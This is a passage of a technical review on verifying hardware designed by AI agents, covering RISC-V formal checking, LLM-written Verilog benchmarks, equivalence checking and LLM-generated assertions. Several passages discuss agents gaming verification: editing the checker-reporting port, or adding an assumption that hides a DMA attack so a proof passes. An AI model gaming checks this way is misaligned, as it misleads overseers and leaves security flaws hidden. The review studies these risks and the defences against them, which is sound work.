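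False reports to the checker are a remote worry with a human design team, but a more serious one when an agent is rewarded for passing. One of the tournament's ten accepted changes restructured a performance counter in the RVFI logic, so the agents could edit at least part of the code that reports to the checker. AI Beat describes no misuse, and a simulation that compares memory contents would expose many false reports. It would still be safer to prevent the agents from editing the port's code, or to check its reports against the memory bus, for which riscv-formal has optional checks.

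Researchers have also tested riscv-formal by planting faults. In *Identification of ISA-Level Mutation-Classes for Qualification of RISC-V Formal Verification* (2023), Funck, Ahmadi-Pour and colleagues derived classes of possible violations from the instruction-set specification. They put one example of each class into MicroRV32, an open-source processor, and ran riscv-formal on each faulty version, but it missed several of the faults. They argue that the usual coverage measures don't help here, since a formal tool that catches one fault of a given type will probably catch all similar ones. The tool instead needs to be tested on whether it observes every kind of behaviour in the specification. A tool that checks only registers, for instance, can't find a fault on the memory bus.

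riscv-formal has grown since Wolf's 2017 presentation, when it could not check control and status registers, which hold settings such as interrupt controls. It now has checks for those. YosysHQ's list of supported instructions still has no floating-point arithmetic and no atomic instructions, which programs on several processor cores use to coordinate access to memory.

### A specification that already existed

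Neither project had to define how a correct processor behaves, because the RISC-V documents already did so in enough detail for others to turn them into programs such as Spike and the models in riscv-formal. By contrast, the engineers in Dessouky and colleagues' study could not write properties for almost half of the planted bugs.

The specification also doesn't depend on the processor's internal design. The same ADDI model works for a five-stage pipeline and for a processor that reorders instructions, so the tournament's agents could restructure the pipeline without anyone rewriting the checks. RISC-V International (2025) describes TestRIG, a testing system that uses an extended version of the RVFI port to compare designs ranging from the small Ibex to Toooba, a 64-bit out-of-order processor.

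Because other people wrote the specification and Spike, a misreading by the agent should show up as a mismatch, which it might not if the agent had also written the assertions. Spike and riscv-formal are not fully independent, however. YosysHQ formally compares their instruction models, so a mistake common to both could pass either project's checks. Wolf also reports that riscv-formal found bugs in Spike, the RISC-V specification and three processors.

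Public specifications tend to come with public implementations, so the models behind Design Conductor may have seen open-source RISC-V processors during training. That would make VerCore a weaker demonstration of design ability. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) acknowledge this objection in *Design Conductor 2.0* and call it "a specious point" in a footnote, without arguing against it there.

The objection does not affect whether VerCore is correct, because a comparison with Spike tests the RTL regardless of its origin. It does matter for predicting how well the agent will do on a design unlike any public one. A model trained on public designs might also reproduce their mistakes, such as the JALR bug, which YosysHQ's page says turned up in several implementations.

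The follow-up shows more convincingly than the footnote that the agent can do more than reproduce familiar processors. The developers rebuilt the agent around models released in April 2026 and had it design VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method for compressing language models' working memory. Google had announced TurboQuant only that March, and the developers knew of no existing hardware for it. The agent worked for about 80 hours and designed the chip's architecture itself, whereas the earlier version had needed a precise specification.

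For VerTQ, the agent also did not have the exact oracle it had for VerCore. The agent compared the chip with Python software, but the chip rounds numbers differently, so small mismatches were normal. It had to investigate each mismatch and decide whether it was a bug or an acceptable loss of accuracy. One was a bug in a unit that computes exponentials. Because computing capacity was limited, the full-system test, which used data from a 36-layer language model, ran with a context of only 64 tokens.

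The new agent still relied on simulation, and the paper reports no formal proofs. How much its tests are worth depends on the circuit:

| Design | Tests reported | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption core | Official test vectors and about 100,000 random ones | A standard Python cryptography library |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 918,000 vectors, including corner cases | A model based on Python's NumPy library |
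| Network switch with built-in summing of data | About 23,000 packets | Testbenches that the agent wrote |

Random tests are good at finding wrong table entries in the AES core. The core contains 160 copies of a 256-entry substitution table, and each encrypted block looks up one entry in every copy. With 100,000 random blocks, a test would use each entry about 390 times, and a wrong entry would corrupt the output. Random tests are more likely to miss rare faults in floating-point arithmetic. A fault as rare as the Pentium's would have had about one chance in ten thousand of appearing in 918,000 random tests. Adding corner cases improves those odds only if one of them triggers the fault.

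Krishna and colleagues now call human review the major bottleneck. The oracle needs human review too, because when an agent writes its own specification, someone still has to decide whether it is the right one.

### Security properties that neither project checked

Neither VerCore's requirements nor the published account of the tournament mentions privilege levels or memory protection, the mechanisms that stop one program from reading another's data. The VerCore paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the paper reports no run of Linux, which ordinarily uses these mechanisms. These omissions may be acceptable for a small controller that runs one trusted program, but they mean that the two projects provide no evidence about whether agents can build an access check that withstands an attacker.

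They did not check for timing leaks either. The RISC-V instruction set specifies what a division returns but leaves the number of cycles to the designer, so Spike and riscv-formal accept any timing as long as the processor does not hang. One of the tournament's winning changes moved division into a separate unit that takes several cycles. If that unit finishes early for some operands, it leaks information about them, as the multiplier with the zero shortcut did, and still passes every functional check. Predicting that backward branches will be taken is less of a concern, because the timing depends on which branches a program takes, and the leakage contract seq-ct already lets an attacker learn that.

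Selecting for speed makes this gap more dangerous. Fadiheh and colleagues made an edit to Rocket that opened it to the Orc attack. The edited processor was faster and passed its functional tests, so a tournament that started from Rocket and used the same rules would probably have kept the edit. To reject it, the project would need another acceptance test, such as a two-copy check for leaks.

The follow-up's instructions for VerTQ also ruled out "any error handling logic", which is a reasonable shortcut for a prototype but risky if someone later connects the block to untrusted software. The paper reports no check that the AES core erases its key after use or resists an attacker who measures its power consumption. Encrypting the test vectors correctly does not establish either property.

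If an instruction-set specification includes security rules, a proof that a processor meets the specification covers those rules too. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* describes a processor whose instructions enforce fine-grained memory protection. A team from Oxford, Cambridge and lowRISC checked that, for any stream of instructions, the processor performs the same memory operations as its specification in Sail, a formal language for describing instruction sets. People designed CHERIoT-Ibex, but the same check would work on a processor written by an agent. An agent-written processor would still need a separate check for leaks, such as UPEC, which found one in CHERIoT-Ibex.

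## Verilog written by language models: tests, equivalence and security

The agent that built VerCore could compare it with Spike, a reference model, because RISC-V is a public standard. Most blocks on a chip have no reference model. When a language model writes one of these blocks from an English description, the main evidence that it works is a testbench, which may also come from a language model. Measurements of how often such code passes its tests but is still wrong range from under a tenth to about three quarters, depending on the tests and on whether "wrong" includes insecure.

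### Two lines that agree on 16,384 tests

Suppose a block should accept a request for `len` bytes starting at `addr` only if `addr` plus `len` is at most `limit`. All three are 8-bit numbers. A language model might write the first line below, and the second is a trusted reference:

```
assign ok_new = (addr + len <= limit);
assign ok_ref = (addr <= limit) && (len <= limit - addr);
```

A testbench sets `limit` to 127 and tries every address from 0 to 127 with every length from 1 to 128. The tests include requests that end exactly at the limit and requests that end one byte past it. The two lines agree on all 16,384 tests.

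*Equivalence checking* looks for a disagreement on any input. The tool connects both designs to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 when their results differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a *miter*. The tool then asks a SAT solver for inputs that satisfy:

`ok_new(addr, len, limit) ≠ ok_ref(addr, len, limit)`

One solution is addr = 100, len = 200 and limit = 127. The true sum is 300, but Verilog computes it in 8 bits because every operand has 8 bits, so the result wraps round to 44. Since 44 is below the limit, the new line accepts a request that runs far past the limit. If the engineer widens the sum to nine bits, the solver finds no solution, which proves that the lines agree on all 16.8 million combinations of inputs.

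Random tests over the full range would also catch this bug, because more than a third of random addresses and lengths expose it at that limit. With 32-bit signals and a limit of 4,095, only about one pair in a million exposes it. Number widths also cause mismatches in real designs. In *EquivFusion* (2026), a solver found that a Verilog circuit with 32-bit outputs differed from its PyTorch specification because the circuit sign-extended intermediate values differently.

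If the designs have internal state, the tool has to show that they agree on every clock cycle. It can do this by induction, as with the lock register. It can raise false alarms here too, especially if the two designs store their state differently.

### Scoring models by equivalence

*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, December 2025) scored language models this way. Its designs came from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures small circuits from many contributors together. The team built tasks from 1,572 projects by deleting one module at a time and asking a model to write the missing module, given only the rest of the code. Removing near-duplicates left 3,062 tasks. The team then used its equivalence script to compare each original module with itself, and kept the 1,114 tasks on which the script worked without adjustment. The average task has 118 lines.

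The script uses the open-source tool Yosys. It checks logic without state with a plain SAT query and the rest by induction over up to 30 cycles. Ghorab and colleagues warn that the script may miss differences that appear only in longer runs.

The study tested eleven open models. The best, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, wrote valid Verilog 86.8 percent of the time and an equivalent module 23.4 percent of the time. For three models, the study also ran the projects' own testbenches, and 95 to 97 percent of the valid code passed. At that rate, about 72 percent of the Qwen modules that passed their tests would lack a proof of equivalence. The testbenches were weak; the median project had one assertion and 67 percent code coverage.

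The 23.4 percent probably understates how many modules were usable, because some of the unproved ones may still work in their projects. The model had no specification, so it had to guess what each module should do from the surrounding code. Its version could differ from the original only on inputs that the project never produces. Induction failures could also have lowered the scores, and the script had already failed on almost two thirds of the modules when comparing them with themselves. The figure is still much better evidence than a pass from a testbench that accepts nearly everything that compiles.

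The scores are also a year old and cover no closed models. *NotSoTiny 26 07*, the July 2026 release, has 1,146 tasks from newer manufacturing runs, so language models are less likely to have seen them in training.

### Tests from a language model

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVeriFix*, measured how far an engineer can trust generated tests. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already old when the paper appeared in September 2025. Their method has three steps:

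1. A language model reads the description and writes a reference model in Python, along with test inputs.
2. If the inputs exercise less than 85 percent of the Python lines, the model learns which lines they missed and writes more.
3. A second language model writes the Verilog and revises it whenever its outputs differ from those of the Python model.

The team then ran the evaluation tests of established benchmarks on the designs that had passed. On RTLLM v2.0, a set of 50 design tasks, the coverage feedback in step 2 reduced the share of GPT-4's passing designs that were wrong from 28.4 percent to 7.6 percent. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-3.5's share fell from about 30 percent to below 12 percent.

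In Encarsia, each of two fuzzers found the same planted processor bugs with and without coverage feedback. Here, the feedback removed most of the false passes, perhaps because the designs are much smaller. In a four-state machine, an unexecuted branch often means that the tests never checked one of the required transitions.

The feedback can't fix an error in the reference. On RTLLM v2.0, 6 percent of the Python reference models were wrong, which could account for much of the remaining 7.6 percent. Tests that cover the Python code can also miss mistakes that are possible only in Verilog. For example, the range check would be a single line in Python, which one test would cover completely. The reference would be correct because Python integers don't wrap round, but the coverage report wouldn't lead the language model to test a large length. The benchmarks' own tests are also finite, so the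 true share of wrong designs may be higher.

Generated tests can also reject a correct design. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a testbench that expected a 64-bit constant with the wrong bits set. The language model changed only comments about timing in its first revision of the testbench and corrected the constant in its second. An agent revising the design to satisfy the faulty testbench could have made a correct circuit wrong.

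### Scores from 2026

Newer models do much better on the older benchmarks. *CktFormalizer* (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol 100 turns per problem to compile and repair its Verilog. The agent scored at least 93.9 percent on every measure on VerilogEval, whose tasks come from a teaching website. On two other benchmarks, its lowest scores were 74.0 percent (RTLLM) and 55.3 percent (ResBench).

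Models succeed less often when they get only one attempt per task. In *GateTruth* (August 2026), GPT-5 solved 43 of 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 42 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 38. The difference between the first two means little, since their scores overlapped heavily in repeated runs.

*GRADE-RTL* (September 2026) puts generated Verilog through several checks, ending with functional equivalence, and allows a few rounds of repair. It tested nine models on ten designs. The encryption standard AES-128 and the hash function SHA-256 were among the designs that the fewest models solved, while several models solved PRESENT, a simpler cipher.

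Official test vectors will expose a faulty cipher because it produces wrong ciphertext, but functional tests can overlook a missing protection because its absence may not change any output they check.

### Protections missing from the request

*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles the lock register. A language model wrote a configuration register that software can write once and then lock. The register passed its read and write tests. But the block also had an interface for direct memory access (DMA), which lets other devices write without going through the processor, and that interface did not check the lock. An attacker could use it to change the locked settings.

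The benchmark, published in January 2026, has 924 tasks, 599 in Verilog and the rest in C for firmware. They cover 76 entries in CWE, the public catalogue of weakness types. A group of language-model agents built each task:

1. One agent turned a weakness into a specification with separate lists of functional and security requirements.
2. A second agent wrote a secure reference design from the specification, while a third wrote a test for each requirement without seeing that design.
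3. A fourth agent examined any failed test, decided whether the specification, the design or the test was at fault, and sent it back for correction.
4. A final filter kept tasks whose tests covered at least 80 percent of the code and caught at least half of a set of planted faults.

The models received only the functional requirements. On the first version that compiled, Gemini 3 Pro Preview met 93.9 percent of the functional requirements and 42.5 percent of the security requirements, the highest scores on both. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.7 and 37.5 percent, and GPT-5.1 scored 91.7 and 40.0 percent. Feedback on functional errors raised Gemini's scores to 97.7 and 46.1 percent. The feedback helped little with security because a missing protection rarely causes a functional failure.

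These figures depend on the quality of the tests. One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, powered all the agents that built the benchmark, so the same misunderstanding could have entered the specification, the reference and the tests. Human experts audited 100 tasks and found them largely sound. On average the tests caught 70.2 percent of the planted faults, so some designs that passed the security tests may also be insecure.

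*Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) investigated where real projects record security requirements that a prompt might not state. In OpenTitan, 28 blocks list a total of 283 security countermeasures, all of them in machine-readable configuration files. A human designer can consult those files, but a language model that gets only the functional description has to infer the countermeasures, so it may seem unfair to fail the model for leaving them out.

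An August 2026 study tested what happens when the model gets more help. Its benchmark has 98 modules from OpenTitan, CVA6 and other open designs, each in four hardware languages. In one type of task, a block handles a secret and has to erase it afterwards, even if the operation ends in an error. A block can encrypt correctly and still fail to erase the secret. The table gives average scores for GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Mimo-v2.5-Pro.

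| What the model had to work with | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification only | 76.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| Its own security analysis, written first | 63.4% | 54.2% | 45.6% |
| The name and description of the weakness | 60.1% | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| Specific requirements from RTL-Obliger | 71.9% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

In the first row, three quarters of the designs that passed their functional tests failed the security tests. When the prompt named the weakness, that share fell to about a sixth. So the models could write many of the protections but didn't add them without being asked. Asking for security also broke some designs that would otherwise have worked, so an engineer who adds a security reminder to a prompt has to run the functional tests again.

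RTL-Obliger, the team's method, reduces that damage. A language model first lists the registers and operations in the specification. A conventional program then compares the list with patterns of known weaknesses and reports gaps, such as a key register that is never cleared when the operation finishes. The model writes a working design before making local edits to close the gaps. The patterns cover the same five families of weakness as the benchmark, so the method may help less with flaws that no pattern covers. The models also ran with extended reasoning off and might do better with it on.

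### From 60,000 designs to planted flaws

These benchmarks run security tests, whereas an earlier study used formal proof. In *All Artificial, Less Intelligence*, Gadde, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had four models each write 500 versions of 30 design tasks. They checked the 60,000 designs with a commercial formal tool, using assertions for ten weakness types, and at least 60 percent were vulnerable. One task was to write a register interface with a lock bit that must work even in debug mode. Among the versions that compiled, the pass rate was 67 percent for Text-Davinci-003, 18 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and zero for LLaMA.

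The models are long obsolete, but the study shows how a security proof can mislead on its own. One assertion required that a reserved address always read as zero. A useless block that outputs zero for every address would satisfy it. Gadde and colleagues acknowledge that designs which passed may still be functionally wrong. Their percentages are also hard to compare with the 2026 scores, because some of their prompts stated the required protection. One said that only three particular senders were allowed to write to a buffer.

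*SecRTL-Bench* (November 2026) tests whether models can detect, locate and repair 413 vulnerabilities of 31 types planted in real open-source blocks. The repairs passed functional checks consistently more often than security checks, a weakness they share with new designs.

Most of this work tests what a block does at its ports. Yang and colleagues chose only weaknesses that a simulation can observe there, which excludes power consumption, for example. *LeakyHDL* (Awal, Di Campli and colleagues, 2026) covers side channels and cryptographic hardware in its study of vulnerabilities in generated designs. A generated multiplier with the zero shortcut would be a simple example of a side-channel leak.

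### Where the reference comes from

Equivalence checking would catch the unchecked DMA interface if the reference design checked the lock there. But a new block usually has no reference design, and someone who already had a correct one would have little need for a model to write another. Equivalence checking shows only that the two designs match, so someone still has to establish that the reference is correct.

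A flawed reference is worse than none if engineers treat agreement with it as proof of security. The multiplier that finishes early when an operand is zero leaks information through its timing. Generated code that copied this shortcut would pass an equivalence check against the multiplier. Code that fixed the leak by making every multiplication take eight steps would fail, because its `done` signal would sometimes rise later than in the reference. NotSoTiny's references have a similar problem. People sent these designs for manufacture, but the designs' own testbenches checked very little.

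When engineers want to change a design without changing its behaviour, they can use the existing RTL as the reference. For debugging tasks, *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) often compares a model's repair with the developers' fixed version. Zheng and colleagues describe FormalRTL, a system that instead uses a software model as the specification and formally checks generated RTL against it. This works well for arithmetic, where the program may be short and well tested. For a block that grants access to memory, someone would first have to write the security rules into the software.

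Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, tried to do without a reference altogether. They had four language models from different developers each write five versions of a design, and used a formal tool to group the versions that were provably equivalent. If the largest group contained designs from all four models, they accepted it. The models were Qwen 3 Coder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, all older than the August 2026 paper by a year or more. Official testbenches, which the method itself does not use, then showed which groups were correct:

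| Models represented in the largest group | Tasks accepted, of 70 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 |
| At least three | 23 | 20 |
| At least two | 34 | 29 |
| Any number | 70 | 44 |

Agreement between all four models is therefore strong evidence of correctness, but they agreed on only 27 percent of the tasks. With 19 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share correct is 75 to 99 percent.

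Proof made a large difference to these results. When the team instead grouped the same designs by their behaviour on generated tests, between 43 and 84 percent of the groups containing designs from all four models were correct, depending on which model had written the tests. For one data encoder, four faulty designs ended up in the same group as sixteen good ones because none of Claude's tests triggered the difference.

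The method relies on different models making different mistakes, which is less likely with security flaws. Chen and colleagues found that a model's repeated attempts at a task tend to have similar weaknesses. With five attempts per task instead of one, the share of security requirements that Gemini 3 Pro Preview met at least once rose only from 46.1 to 52.5 percent. If four models are given the same functional description and all leave the DMA interface unprotected, a formal tool could correctly prove their designs equivalent, and the method would accept them.

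## Assertions written by language models

An assertion can expose a mistake in a generated design, provided the assertion is right. Language models now also write assertions, helper invariants and assumptions. The harm from a mistake in one of these depends on how the formal tool uses it. A wrong assumption can hide a real attack, whereas a wrong helper invariant only wastes time, because the tool has to prove it before using it. A wrong assertion either fails, which an engineer will notice, or passes while checking too little.

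### Helper invariants

The proof for the harmless lock register needed the invariant that the count never exceeds 999. Suppose a language model gets the number wrong:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) count <= 499);`

The tool finds a run in which the count reaches 500 and rejects the line. The model can then try again.

Tools often check the helpers and the target property as a set, assuming all of them in one cycle and checking all of them in the next. A false helper still can't lead to a proof, even though the tool assumes it. If any assertion in the set is false, some run has a first cycle in which an assertion fails. If that is the starting cycle, the base case fails. Otherwise, every assertion held one cycle earlier, so the transition between the two cycles is a counterexample to the induction step.

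Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Large Lemma Miners*, tested whether models can find such helpers, which they call lemmas. Each of their 94 tasks was a true property that one-step induction could not prove. One concerned an arbiter, a circuit that grants access to two requesters in turn. If requester 1 is asking while requester 0 has the grant, requester 1 must get the grant next. Induction fails because the solver may start with both grants on. Every model solved this task, for instance with a lemma that both grants are never on together:

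`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) ~(ack0 && ack1));`

Between them, the four models solved 82 of the 94 tasks. The best, GPT-5, solved 68 in conversations of up to five rounds, and 767 of the 1,053 lemmas it proposed in them were correct. On two of the unsolved tasks, a model proposed lemmas that would have worked, but the search through the candidates timed out. The total slightly overstates the models' ability because their prompts contained the answers to 17 tasks. They solved 65 of the other 77.

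A language model can help most when a proof is missing a fact that is simple for an engineer but awkward for IC3, which works on individual bits. *CIll* (2026) gives the example of a pipeline whose property becomes provable once the tool is given the fact that r1 + r2 = r3 + r4.

Newer models can write helper assertions for industrial designs. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, tested an agent called AFRA on 587 properties, many of them from production GPU and CPU designs. Using the model GPT-6.1-sol and usually four hours per task, AFRA proved 80.5 percent of the properties, averaged over 13 families of designs. The same model in an ordinary coding agent proved 36.4 percent, and the best conventional tool proved 10.8 percent. On the production designs, the commercial tool Jasper took a median of 7.3 minutes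 to check a proof with AFRA's helper assertions. Without them, Jasper had not proved the same properties after 12 hours.

Much of the gain came from a search for loops of unreachable states. Suppose the lock register's counter and the line that clears the lock both wait for an enable input. The solver can start at 65,535, hold the enable at 0 for any number of cycles, and then clear the lock. A larger k excludes this run only if the tool also forbids repeated states, which takes a lot of computation. Another helper can also exclude it, so AFRA finds such loops and shows them to the model first. On the production designs, this raised the average share of properties proved from 36.7 to 74.2 percent.

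An agent could also get a proof by editing the design or adding an assumption. Ding and colleagues prevent this by accepting only the agent's assertion file, checking that it adds no assumptions, and attaching it to a fresh copy of the design. Human experts had written or reviewed all 587 target properties, so the agent never had to specify what the designs should do.

### Assertions that fail, and assertions that pass too easily

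A model that confuses two SystemVerilog operators might write this for the lock register:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) set_lock |-> lock);`

The operator `|->` requires the lock to be 1 in the same cycle as the request, but the register changes only at the next tick. The assertion therefore fails even on a correct block, and the counterexample makes the mistake easy to see. GPT-5 once mixed up `|->` and `|=>`, which checks the next cycle, in Peled and colleagues' tests.

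The next assertion passes, even on the faulty block whose lock opens by itself:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) (set_lock && !lock) |=> lock);`

The assertion checks that the lock is set, but not that it stays set. A vacuity check doesn't catch this gap, because software sets the lock in some runs and so triggers the assertion.

A third assertion passes because it copies the bug:

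`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) (lock && count != 65535) |=> lock);`

A model working from the RTL could easily write this, since it describes exactly what the code does.

### A snapshot of existing RTL

An exact description of the code is useful when an AI agent is about to restructure a block that already works. Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI mess my RTL?*, built a tool for this purpose called SVApshot. It works as follows:

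1. A language model reads a module's RTL and a set of rules for writing assertions, and drafts a first set.
2. The formal tool reports syntax errors and the model corrects them. After ten failed attempts, SVApshot deletes assertions until the rest compile.
3. The model adds assertions until it produces only duplicates.
4. The formal tool tries to prove each assertion. If one fails, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it with the help of the counterexample.
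5. The proven assertions form the snapshot. After someone edits the RTL, the tool runs them again, and a failure points to changed behaviour.

SVApshot treats the original RTL as correct, so when an assertion and the design disagree, it always changes the assertion.

The team tried this with GPT-4.1 mini on 14 modules, each 24 to 419 lines long, from company projects and the open-source processor Sargantana. Checker coverage is the share of the design that the proven assertions check.

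| Module | Assertions proven | Checker coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic unit | 35 of 46 | 100% |
| Multiplier | 81 of 115 | 98.9% |
| 4-bit divider | 8 of 10 | 96.6% |
| Arbiter for page-table requests | 33 of 37 | 95.7% |
| Counter of 1 bits in a word | 3 of 59 | 93.9% |
| Instruction scoreboard | 12 of 22 | 86.0% |
| 32/64-bit divider | 96 of 128 | 85.6% |
| Edge detector | 19 of 19 | 73.3% |
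| Replacement controller | 29 of 35 | 70.7% |
| Parallel event counter | 6 of 14 | 62.8% |
| Configurable state counter | 4 of 22 | 53.5% |
| Page-table walker | 96 of 107 | 52.8% |
| Branch unit | 12 of 14 | 42.0% |
| Address-translation buffer | 37 of 43 | 39.3% |

The share of assertions that pass is a poor guide to how much of a module they check. The bit counter's three proven assertions cover nearly the whole module because they all concern its only output. The page-table walker passed 90 percent of its assertions, but they cover only about half of the module. The walker and the translation buffer matter for security because processors rely on such units to keep programs out of each other's memory.

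The team also ran two Llama models on six of the modules. On those six, GPT-4.1 mini repaired 43.3 percent of the failing assertions within five attempts, Llama 3.1 405B 43.8 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 25.8 percent. GPT-4.1 mini made most of its repairs on the first attempt, which fixed 27 percent. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes another repair loop, in which the model corrected 59.3 percent of syntax failures. But only 20 of the 101 specifications for which the tool had refuted an assertion fully recovered. An error message usually identifies a syntax mistake, whereas a counterexample requires the model to work out what the hardware does over several cycles.

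To test a snapshot in use, Homs and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to restructure the arbiter without changing its interface. The arbiter passes requests for address translations from an instruction side and a data side to the page-table walker. In shortened form, one of the snapshot's assertions was:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (state == IDLE && data_req && !instr_req && !instr_pending)
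  |-> (to_walker == from_data));
```

When the arbiter is idle and only the data side has a request, that request must go straight through. Claude separated the next-state code from the output code and accidentally moved this connection from the idle state to the state that follows it. The assertion failed on the new version. Another snapshot caught a timing fault that the team had planted in the scoreboard. These two examples show that the method can work, but they don't establish a detection rate.

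An equivalence check between the old and new arbiter should also catch Claude's mistake. It would cover every output, while the snapshot of the translation buffer leaves about 60 percent of that module unchecked. But a failing assertion points directly to the logic at fault, and many assertions stay useful after an engineer changes some behaviour on purpose, when a full equivalence check would fail.

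The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably reach higher coverage. But a better model would not help SVApshot find flaws already in the RTL. If the model correctly asserts that the faulty lock register stays closed once closed, the tool finds the counterexample at a count of 65,535, and SVApshot prompts the model to repair the assertion. Excluding that count makes the assertion pass, so the snapshot contains a version that allows the bug. The model might also add an assertion that the lock opens at 65,535, which would fail when someone fixed the block. SVApshot does list the assertions it could not repair, and an engineer who reads that list might still find a real bug.

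### Assumptions

Some correct assertions fail because the formal tool tries inputs that the rest of the chip would never send. One assertion about the scoreboard failed until Homs and colleagues added an assumption that the flush signal stays at 0:

`assume property (@(posedge clk) !flush);`

They took this as evidence that missing assumptions explain some of the failures. But a processor flushes its pipeline in normal operation, and both VerCore's jump bug and Spectre involve instructions that need flushing. A proof that assumes a whole processor never flushes would not cover any run with a flush. Homs and colleagues warn that premature assumptions can produce false passes, so SVApshot leaves assumptions to engineers.

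A constructed example shows how an automatic repair loop could hide an attack. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a lockable register had a second interface for direct memory access that ignored the lock. Suppose an agent is trying to prove this assertion:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) lock |=> $stable(settings));`

The tool finds a run in which another device overwrites the locked settings. If the agent's task is to make the proof pass, it could decide that the run is unrealistic and add one line:

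`assume property (@(posedge clk) !dma_write);`

The tool now reports a proof for any number of cycles, even though the attack still works. A vacuity check passes because software can still close the lock. The agent could have hidden the attack by adding `!dma_write` to the assertion's trigger instead, but that would have weakened only one assertion, while the assumption affects every property the tool proves with it.

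Ding and colleagues' ban on new assumptions would prevent this. When a proof needs assumptions, engineers can run them as checkers in full-chip simulation, as the Core i7 team did. This assumption would then fail the first time a device wrote to the block.

### Three systems for security assertions

Several systems generate assertions specifically for security. They differ in what the model works from and in how they test the results.

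| | Assertain | LASA | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | RTL, lists of known weaknesses, a threat model | Documentation and summaries of the RTL | A property and template from a person, and the RTL |
| Test for vacuity | The prompt forbids trivial assertions | A language model judges each property | None reported |
| Measure of coverage | Number of weakness types addressed | Coverage from a formal tool | None reported |
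| Bugs found | 89 "architectural flaws" in 11 designs | Five in a contest version of OpenTitan | None sought, as all designs were correct |

*Assertain* (Tarek, Saha and colleagues, 2026) generates assertions without a specification. It uses a language model to classify the design, for instance as a memory component, then looks up the weaknesses typical of that class and keeps those that also fit the user's threat model. GPT-5 writes assertions for each remaining weakness. This produced 395 correct assertions, compared with 245 from GPT-5 alone. However, the scores for valid syntax and correct function are identical on every design, so the second score adds no evidence about what the assertions mean.

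When an assertion fails, Tarek and colleagues treat the failure as a possible gap in the design, the opposite of SVApshot's rule. This can reveal a missing protection, but it can also turn the model's guess into a requirement. One assertion for a serial-port subsystem requires every debug read to return one of two constants:

`(dbg_sel && dbg_en) |-> (dbg_rdata == 32'hDEADBEEF || dbg_rdata == 32'hCAFEBABE)`

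A design that returned zeros would protect the data equally well but would fail the assertion. Another assertion requires a password checker to change its stored hash so that an attacker can't replay an old login. That requirement may be sensible, but someone who knows the product has to decide. The 89 flaws are therefore better understood as questions for the designer than as confirmed bugs.

*LASA* draws on documents, so its assertions are more likely to contradict faulty RTL. *LASSO*, by Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, presents the same method and results under a new name. The system measures coverage with a formal tool and requests more assertions while coverage is below 80 percent. Coverage averaged about 88 percent over eight blocks.

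The vacuity test is weaker. The prompt contains nine theorems about vacuity, and the model must judge each property by them. Several of these theorems concern how much time or memory a vacuity check needs, so no property can satisfy or violate them. A formal tool can check for vacuity directly, and Mashnoor and colleagues use one to do this after each proof.

Besides the leaked HMAC key, LASA's five bugs include a serial port that reported parity errors with parity checking switched off. The assertion for that bug states the missing condition clearly. The assertion for another bug is less convincing, because it checks only that a signal has a definite value, whereas the bug was that some error-detection logic ignored the signal. For all five bugs, the researchers added threat models, asset lists and hardware details to the prompts, so the model had more information than the documentation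 alone provides.

In *PALM*, Afsharmazayejani and Tan (2026) leave the choice of property to a person, so the system only has to find the right module and signals and fill in a template. Even so, they found that most attempts failed. They ran 60 tests on 22 designs they considered correct, so a failing assertion should mean that the system had misapplied the property. The best arrangement, which used conventional program analysis to choose the signals and a language model to write the assertion, passed 45 percent of the tests. When a language model did both, 26.7 percent passed.

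Some of those failures may not be the system's fault. One property requires RSA's output to differ from the message, but basic RSA leaves the messages 0 and 1 unchanged, so a correct circuit can violate the property. It accounts for only three of the 60 tests, but it shows that a person can supply a wrong requirement too.

### Evidence about the designer's intent

An assertion can be valid, proven and non-vacuous without expressing what the designer meant, and the same is true of the contracts that models write for software. Zheng and colleagues point out that a proof on trusted RTL shows only that the assertion agrees with that RTL. Mutation analysis shows whether the assertion can detect a planted fault. For example, the assertion that the lock closes on request would still pass if someone made the lock open after 100 cycles. According to *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*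 (2026), a system called AssertCoder runs mutation analysis automatically and drops any assertion that catches no planted fault.

In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct measure of how much of a specification is captured by generated assertions. They collected 83 open-source designs, each with a specification and a trusted RTL implementation, and made 20 faulty versions of each. They used an equivalence check to remove faults that did not change a design's behavior. Six language models from 2025 then wrote assertions from the specification alone. The team ran the assertions it could prove on the trusted RTL against the faulty versions.

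In a single run, the models' assertions caught between 5.1 and 11.7 percent of the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. About 93 percent of its output had valid syntax, and 21 of its 38 valid assertions per design passed on the trusted RTL. The cone of influence of those assertions covered 65.7 percent of the design, but the proofs used only 23.3 percent. Combining the assertions from three runs caught more faults, 18.5 percent in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

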